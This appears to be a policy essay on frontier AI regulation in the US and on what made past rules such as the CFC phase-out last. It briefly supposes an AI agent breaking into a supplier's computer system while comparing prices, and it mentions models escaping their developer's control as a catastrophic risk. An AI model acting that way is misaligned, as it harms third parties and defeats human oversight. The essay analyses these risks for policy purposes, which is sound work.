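In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how risky their uses were.

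Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and the legislature based a much narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. He signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million if H100 chips rent for $2 an hour. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

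These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a short report on each model, with details such as its intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

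The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so a developer with weak safeguards could comply by describing them honestly, though this might bring bad publicity.

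California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes that legislators had made to win over opponents.

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version | Who gained most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Medium-sized developers |
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | Not required | Large developers |
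| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Startups that expect to grow |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million | All frontier developers |
| Assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state | Large developers |

Even so, many business groups did not support the bill. The committee recorded opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Some of these groups may not have had time to reconsider, because the last amendments were only days old.

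Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter, alongside labour, civil society and AI safety groups. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes OpenAI and Meta as offering "soft support" while warning that different rules in each state could slow American innovation. Anthropic also said it would prefer a federal law.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Hochul's office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. California's law has no comparable regulator. *Regulating the Frontier*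 (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, reports that Illinois has since passed a frontier law too. The report calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Startups below the thresholds

Y Combinator got well over a hundred startups to sign a letter against SB 1047, although a startup with a few dozen employees, like those that signed, would never have had to file a report under the bill. They had several reasons to worry, some stronger than others.

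The best reason for AI-consuming firms to oppose California's SB 1047 was that they might lose open-weight models. The bill originally required developers to be able to shut down their models, which is impossible once thousands of companies have downloaded them. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in Fortune in 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if someone might later have to delete them. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. But developers still had to guard against harm from versions that other people had modified. Meta might have decided that free releases were not worth the legal risk, which could have hurt startups built on its models as much as a ban.

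Higher prices were a weaker reason to oppose the laws. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in sales spends $50 million a year on compliance and passes on the whole cost, raising its prices by 0.5%. If models make up 20% of a coding startup's costs and it earns $10 of profit on every $100 of sales, that profit would fall to $9.91. Delayed model releases could cost the startup more if competitors abroad got better models first.

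Startups also feared that legislators would extend the duties later. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered without a new vote. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, although the revenue threshold exempts small ones from the full duties. Investors also have reason to care about large companies' duties, because they make most of their money from the few startups that become large.

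SB 53 answered most of these objections. It does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and a startup that adapts someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer unless its own work reaches the law's computing threshold. The remaining opposition came mainly from business associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's members include Google, Amazon and Meta, so its position may reflect developers' interests more than their customers'.

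Hospitals, banks and retailers had even less reason to get involved. SB 53 costs them almost nothing and gives them no duties of their own, so unlike European business users, they don't need developers' information to comply. They do get some free information about the models they buy, but this was only a weak reason to support the law. A hospital that wants to know how often a model makes up a drug dose learns little from a report on biological weapons.

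### Overriding state laws

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier, according to TechCrunch. Public Citizen's study showed that most corporate lobbying on AI comes from outside the software industry. Companies such as insurers and carmakers use AI much more than they develop it. Like the largest developers, many of them wanted Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard, but the two groups had different laws in mind.

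In March 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI suggested relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government, and complained that states were considering 781 AI bills. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It also argued that customers should bear more of the responsibility for how a model is used, because developers often cannot see those uses. A bank that supported Google on state laws might have disagreed with it about customers' responsibility.

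Both companies appealed to competition with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that such rhetoric mainly serves companies that want less oversight, because technical leads over China disappear within months while the lost safeguards may not return. This is a fair objection to a permanent exemption from regulation, but a weaker one to replacing several similar state laws with one equally strict federal law.

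Anthropic's comment focused on government testing of models, security at AI companies and stricter chip controls. Two months later the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The US Chamber of Commerce supported this moratorium, but Amodei opposed it in The New York Times, saying it was too blunt for such a fast-moving technology. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

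The moratorium would have helped both developers and business users, because it covered almost every kind of state AI law. A retailer with shops in 40 states might save a lot if Congress overrode state rules on automated hiring, but it would gain nothing if Congress overrode only laws on frontier models, which never applied to it. Since 2025 the federal proposals have become narrower. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that a House draft in June 2026 covered frontier developers and left out most companies that deploy AI. The narrower scope may have reduced opposition from business users, but it also gave them less reason to lobby for the bill.

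That draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July it became the FRONTIER Act, whose duties varied by developer size. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

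Senate negotiators were also willing to override state laws, but wanted more in return. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their September draft gave developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate to let states go further than Congress. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards.

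None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, so none had become law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers. The bill is much better evidence of what Anthropic wants than an endorsement of someone else's bill would be, because Anthropic chose every clause. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

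Anthropic's bill would have required outside evaluators to assess developers, but evaluators could have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits". To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have needed to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have had to consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, noted that the bill did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

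The bill would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, including the one Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Commerce could not have set stricter standards later, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim thought this was indefensible for a company that expects AI to improve so quickly.

However, the draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act on security at AI companies, and it covered the automation of AI research and models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

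Four months before the leak, Commerce had shut down Fable 5 with a letter that took effect immediately. A court hearing would have protected Anthropic from another such order. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Anthropic's bill would still have given Commerce a clear legal route to block a model, which the company had asked for in June, but the route would have been slow.

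### Rival election funds

Some of the same people also spent money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI investors, including Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, started a few months later to oppose it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, so counting all of Anthropic's donations as campaign spending would exaggerate its role.

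The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York City. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state legislature. The $21.3 million is nearly three times what Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter of that year. Leading the Future had reason to spend so much on one race if it thought other legislators would notice what happened to someone who wrote an AI safety law.

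Both networks were much less active in the general election. By 29 October, five days before the vote, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another possible explanation is that spending has more effect in primaries, which often decide who wins safe seats.

PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses filings up to 13 November, puts outside spending at $777.4 million in the primaries and $3.2 billion in general-election races with a declared winner. The AI networks therefore accounted for about 6.5% of the primary spending. The site labels none of the ten largest general-election spenders as an AI group, and the tenth, a cryptocurrency group, spent $72.5 million. The known donors to the two AI networks are mainly developers, their executives and their investors, and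 business users of AI had no comparable fund.

### Three federal bills in December 2026

By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier developers. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte formally joining her. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

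Each bill described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much they would cost developers and in what developers' customers would get.

| Bill | Main requirement | Largest likely cost to developers | Effect on business users |
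| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models; no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations and reports | Little change |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release, with independent evaluators | Sales lost while waiting for approval | Later access to new models |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and liability for harm to third parties | Damages, redesigned models and possibly slower development | Later access, but more protection if a model causes harm |

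Delays would probably cost developers far more than paperwork. A company that hired 20 people at $300,000 each to handle evaluations and reports would spend $6 million a year. If a new model would earn $300 million a month more than the one it replaces, a two-month wait for approval would cost $600 million, a hundred times as much. Developers are therefore likely to oppose the MONITOR Act more strongly than the FRONTIER Act, unless they expect quick approvals. But the White House already runs something close to an approval system, so the MONITOR Act might add less delay than in this example.

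The SAFE AI Act's liability rules give business users a reason to support it. Suppose a retailer asks an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer system to get them. Under current law the supplier might sue the retailer, but under the Act it could hold the developer liable for the model's unintended action. Developers might respond by raising prices to cover such claims or restricting what their agents can do. A large, cautious company might accept that, but a startup that sells agents with few restrictions might not.

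Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy also wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. The bill therefore omits what OpenAI, Google and the Chamber of Commerce wanted most from a federal law, an end to state duties. A developer might have accepted expensive federal duties in return, but none of these bills offers that trade.

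Little is on the public record so far about where businesses stand on the new bills. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, a day after the SAFE AI draft came out, and Hashim and colleagues mention no company's position in their comparison of the bills. The American Innovators Network, a startup association, had earlier welcomed "a clear federal AI framework" from the White House in *AIN Praises White House Leadership on AI*. But its members could want one framework and still oppose all three bills, so general statements like this are a poor substitute for positions on the bills themselves.

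Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which gives companies time to respond, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. Some costs will also come sooner, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A developer that already pays an auditor has less reason to oppose a law that requires one.

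### Limits on how fast AI improves

The SAFE AI Act also contains a more unusual provision, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make developers set limits on how quickly their models improve or on the resources that go into them. The center could also require human oversight of AI research, in effect banning companies from fully automating it.

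Developers' leaders had also begun to discuss limits. On 30 November OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, and that developers could get around the limits by relying more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

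In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published on 30 November, Amodei instead announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The design of a limit determines which developer it hurts. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on a test and a competitor's scores 80. If no model may score above 110 without permission, the competitor can close most or all of the gap while the leader waits for permission to continue. If each company may instead improve its score by at most 10% a year, the leader can reach 110 after a year and the competitor only 88, so the gap grows. A leader should therefore prefer limits on the rate of improvement,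 while a company that has fallen behind should prefer a fixed ceiling.

The choice of test matters for the same reason. A limit based on perplexity would constrain a company whose strength is predicting text before it constrained one that gets more from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objection may well be right, but each company also has an interest in a measure that favors it. Chip sellers could lose from any strict limit, because developers would need less computing power for training. Most business users might lose little if the next model arrived late, because the best one available already does more than they need.

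Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they would probably need government approval. That gives developers who want to slow down a reason to ask for regulation.

### Conviction and advantage

Developers may ask for regulation because their leaders sincerely believe it is needed. A law can also remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. A developer that spends $100 million on tests while the others spend nothing falls behind, so it has reason to want testing required of everyone. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the biggest companies' requests for regulation and wanted Congress to require all of them to accept independent monitors.

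But a duty that applies to everyone may give some companies an advantage. If compliance costs $6 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.06% of its revenue on it, while one with $500 million spends 1.2%. Anthropic also had its own safety policies already, so its support for SB 53 is only weak evidence that it believes in the law.

Anthropic's support for the law is also weak evidence of a plan to crush small competitors, because the law exempts most of them from the full duties. The companies it covers include Google and Meta, which can easily afford to comply. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to burden startups, it should have objected when legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, since that made the law less useful for that purpose.

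Amodei's opposition to the ten-year moratorium is better evidence of conviction, because Anthropic stood to gain from simpler rules and its largest competitors were asking for federal protection from state laws. The October draft would have overridden strict state laws and weakened enforcement against Anthropic, which is evidence against conviction. Conviction may still explain the draft's sections on security and containment, since a company can believe both that AI is dangerous and that regulators will treat the company unfairly.

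Records of private lobbying requests would help separate conviction from competitive advantage as motives. If a developer's lobbyists asked for a duty that a competitor already met and their own company did not, advantage could hardly explain the request. Conviction would be a poor explanation if they asked legislators to require exactly the tests their company already ran and to drop the ones it failed. Researchers could also watch whether a company keeps its position after its market share changes. A leader that supports limits on growth, falls behind and still supports them is more believable than one that switches to supporting a fixed ceiling.

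The SAFE AI Act offers a way to test developers' support for regulation without relying on leaks. Its liability rules would cost the most for developers whose agents do the most work for customers, and it would leave state laws in force. A developer with a large agent business would be acting against its apparent financial interest if it publicly supported both provisions and lobbied for them.

Brockman helped fund the network that campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor, and later called for limits on how powerful AI may become. He may sincerely prefer limits that developers agree on to state laws. If so, he should be willing to fund candidates who would make such limits binding on OpenAI, so his next donations may help show whether he is sincere.

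## What makes a safety rule last

Companies' support for an AI safety rule may fade when executives leave, prices change or a competitor takes the lead. Rules in other industries have faced the same problem, and researchers have several explanations for why some survived.

### Why some regulations survive

The economist Bruce Yandle reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised to find that companies sometimes defended costly rules he wanted to remove. He compared them to bootleggers, who like laws against Sunday alcohol sales because legal bars and shops have to close. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argues that lasting social regulation needs both groups, because neither moral arguments nor political money is enough alone.

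The companies that profit from a rule care most about its details. A 1977 law made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. Producers of dirtier eastern coal also welcomed it, because it removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

Such an alliance collapses when either side loses interest. Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* lists common causes, including new technology and unexpected changes in costs. AT&T's telephone monopoly, for example, kept it out of newer markets that eventually offered more profit than the protected one. The moral side can weaken too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who served in several administrations, finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary dramatically between administrations.

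In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that the American reforms that lasted after Congress passed them broke up the old network of interests around a policy and gave new groups a reason to defend the change. Companies that have paid to comply are one such group, since repeal would help competitors that had spent nothing. By this account, a rule will collapse if opponents attack it before companies have invested in complying, or if it creates more opponents than supporters as it operates. The 2025 diffusion rule on chip exports was vulnerable in the first way, since companies did not yet have to comply when the government abandoned it two days before the deadline.

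Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* finds that companies were more likely to lobby for a 2009 bill to limit carbon emissions if their competitors faced high costs. One supporter, the aluminium producer Alcoa, had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, while its competitor Noranda relied on coal power and threatened to move to Mexico.

In Kennard's model of two companies selling the same product, however, a company gains from a rule only if it raises the competitor's cost per unit by more than twice as much as its own. Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and neither company has any costs before the rule. Each makes a profit of about $1,111. If the rule costs one company $2 a unit and the other $6, the first company's profit rises to $1,156. If the rule costs the other company only $3 a unit, the first company's profit falls to $1,089.

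Leading firms' support for a safety rule should disappear as competitors catch up. But by then the competitors have made their own investments, so they may have less reason to oppose the rule.

According to Kennard's summary, the political scientist David Vogel argued that countries with strict standards spread them through trade. They restrict access to their markets, which helps their own companies against competitors from countries with weaker rules. Foreign exporters that have adapted may then want the same rule at home. This works only if the market is large and making a separate version for it is expensive. The effect may be weaker for AI than for cars, since a developer can withhold a model from one country without building another factory.

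### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity, paid for research but resisted regulation. In 1980 it helped organise CFC producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose new limits.

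DuPont changed sides in two steps. In September 1986, a year after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, it endorsed an international limit on CFC emissions. DuPont said substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if companies had the right incentives. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required a 50% cut by 1998. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone loss had begun over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

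Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why a treaty restricting CFCs suited DuPont. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, when an American ban on most aerosol uses left producers with too much capacity. Companies expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for substitutes by restricting CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too.

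Some observers suggest that DuPont supported the ban because its CFC patents had expired. DuPont officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe, though they had an obvious reason to deny it. Others claim that the industry already had a substitute. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested this by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 leading substitutes and comparing them with patents on similar industrial chemicals.

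Patents on CFC substitutes rose by about 400% after the treaty, or by 135% according to another method. The rise was gradual, whereas companies with finished inventions would probably have rushed to patent them in 1987. DuPont knew which chemicals were promising but still had most of the work to do. Modest limits encouraged research, which made stricter limits cheaper to accept later. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so companies had less to gain from staying outside it.

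DuPont profited from scarcity as well as from new products. One of its managers said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in the industry earned their profits "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Congress took some of the profit with a windfall tax in 1990.

DuPont's support also had limits. It had wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition and resisted restrictions on HCFCs, substitutes that still damaged the ozone layer, though less. Congress restricted them anyway. DuPont helped establish a rule it profited from, but scientists and environmental groups pushed the rule further than the company wanted.

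### What the users of CFCs did

Companies that bought CFCs responded in very different ways, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). European aerosol makers at first waited for the chemical industry to supply a replacement. After a few began advertising "ozone friendly" products, the rest switched to hydrocarbons, which required new equipment but were cheaper than HCFCs.

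Electronics companies had insisted they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and the American military required suppliers to use CFC solvents. But in 1988 AT&T and the chemical company Petroferm announced a natural alternative, and other companies redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

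Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers moved much more slowly. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. They had close ties to the chemical producers and waited for new refrigerants from them. They could bear higher chemical prices because the chemicals were a small part of the final cost. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $1, a tenfold rise in their price would add less than 2% to the refrigerator's cost.

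The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many American industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than expected. Their early complaints were therefore a poor guide to what the rule would cost them. Companies that no longer needed CFCs also had little reason to want them back.

### A repeal and a rollback

Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1988 and repealed the expansion the following year. The IBM Center for The Business of Government says older people objected to paying premiums right away for benefits they would receive later. AI safety rules have a similar weakness, because developers pay for tests now but nobody can see the accidents the tests prevent.

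A current dispute over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) shows that companies will defend a rule they have paid to follow. HFCs replaced many CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and DuPont later supported phasing them out too. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) delayed the grocery industry's deadlines for replacing HFC equipment. President Trump announced the delay alongside supermarket executives, whose companies buy the equipment.

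Manufacturers had already invested in replacements for HFCs, and two industry groups sued the EPA over these "nonrecoverable" costs (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). One of them, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, is a group that DuPont had helped to organise, under a different name, against CFC rules. A distributors' association called the EPA's delay "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*).

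The industry was not united, however. *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reports that Alta Refrigeration, the manufacturer in question, sued because it thought the EPA had not relaxed the rules enough. Firms that had already invested were determined to defend the rule, but this did not stop the administration from weakening it. The law did at least allow those firms to go to court.

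### Tests for a lasting AI rule

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any AI rule:

1. Do its supporters gain from safety itself or from scarcity?
2. Do business users gain anything?
3. Can the president or an agency reverse it alone?
4. Would its supporters still want it if prices fell or another company took the lead?

DuPont's example shows that support based on scarcity can last long enough to establish a rule. But either the scarcity has to last until other companies have adapted, or the supporters need a new product to sell once it ends. In AI, prices fall so quickly that neither is likely.

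Business users might gain cheaper insurance, clearer liability or assurance about what they are buying. Suppose 2,000 companies use AI agents to make payments, and an insurer that can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones charges each company $60,000 a year. If credible audits let it charge $20,000 for the safer agents and every company chooses one, together they save $80 million a year.

Each company would save only $40,000, too little to pay for a $500,000 lobbying campaign. But auditors would depend on the rule for income, and insurers might depend on it to set prices. Both could have enough at stake to defend it. Patashnik argues that lasting reforms create new interest groups of this kind.

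The table applies the questions to three designs.

| Question | Chip export limit | Ban on foreign models | Audited duties on developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What do business supporters gain? | More chips at home or weaker competitors | Less competition from cheap models | Trust in their products, or higher costs for competitors |
| Do business users gain? | Rarely | No, many lose cheap models | Yes, if audits help with insurance, liability or choosing a model |
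| Can the executive reverse it alone? | Yes, if it is only a Commerce rule | Yes, unless Congress or a state passed it | Not if it is in a federal or state law |
| Would support survive a change in price or leader? | Chip buyers' support probably would not | Only if American models stayed competitive | More likely, if users and auditors also support it |

Chip buyers have less reason to defend an export limit once chips are plentiful. Its remaining supporters would then be mainly legislators and others worried about China. Few companies would profit from keeping the limit, and Nvidia would still gain from repeal. The remaining support may be enough while both parties distrust China. A law would protect the limit better than a Commerce Department rule, since Trump allowed H200 chip sales to China without asking Congress. However, the AI Overwatch Act's ban on more advanced chips could lapse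 after a year and a half, so its supporters might soon have to persuade Congress again.

A general ban on foreign models looks the least durable of the three. It would raise startups' monthly bills, and they would lose more as Chinese models improved. If good American open-weight models became as cheap as Chinese ones, most users would stop objecting, but closed-model developers would also gain little from keeping the ban. It might then survive only because nobody cared enough to repeal it. A narrower ban for government work is more likely to last, because the startups' own association has accepted stricter rules for that work.

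Safety duties could last longer if they are audited, because developers would already have paid for testing teams and records. A developer that newly took the lead might still want weaker rules, although it would probably have had to comply with the existing ones while it was catching up. The White House's instruction to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 is easier to undo than a law. A president cannot repeal California's or New York's safety laws, but Congress could override them. A federal law that leaves stricter state rules in place is therefore more resilient.

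Falling computing prices could also create new opponents, because safety laws would reach more developers. If computing costs halved every year, the cost of a training run large enough to bring a developer under California's law would fall from $140 million to less than $9 million after four years. Revenue thresholds would limit this opposition.

### Whom a lasting rule protects

A rule that leading developers support may last because it protects them from competition. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. Yandle notes that drug companies with approved products benefit when consumer groups support a cautious approval process. Similarly, an AI law could require the same tests that the largest developers already run. A newcomer with a better testing method would then have to pay for the required tests as well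 as its own.

Industries do not always capture their regulators completely. Yandle cites the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that regulators must balance competing demands and so serve at least part of the public interest. But a compromise between industries can still ignore the public's interests. Chip makers and computer makers settled their dispute over Japanese chips in 1991 without having to consider people who bought neither product. AI developers and business users could likewise agree on audits that reduce legal costs but miss the most dangerous behaviour.

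Defenders of audited duties can reply that thresholds and independent auditors limit this problem. Thresholds such as California's $500 million in revenue make it harder for large developers to burden startups, but they do not ensure public safety. Someone can remove many of the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars, and most duties on large developers would not apply to that person.

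Independent auditors are therefore the more important part of the reply, but their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. If a developer pays an auditor $5 million a year and can replace it, the auditor risks that income by failing a model. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers, so auditors would not gain business by being lenient. The regulator could also set the result that developers must achieve and let them choose the method, which would leave room for newcomers with better ideas.

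Leading developers may like such a rule less, since they would lose control over the auditors and some of their advantage over newcomers. It would then depend more on support from business users, insurers and the public to survive. Tracking how often auditors delayed a leading developer's model would help show whether developers had captured the system. If auditors delayed none over many releases, the models might all be safe or the audits might be too easy, and reports of serious incidents would help show which.
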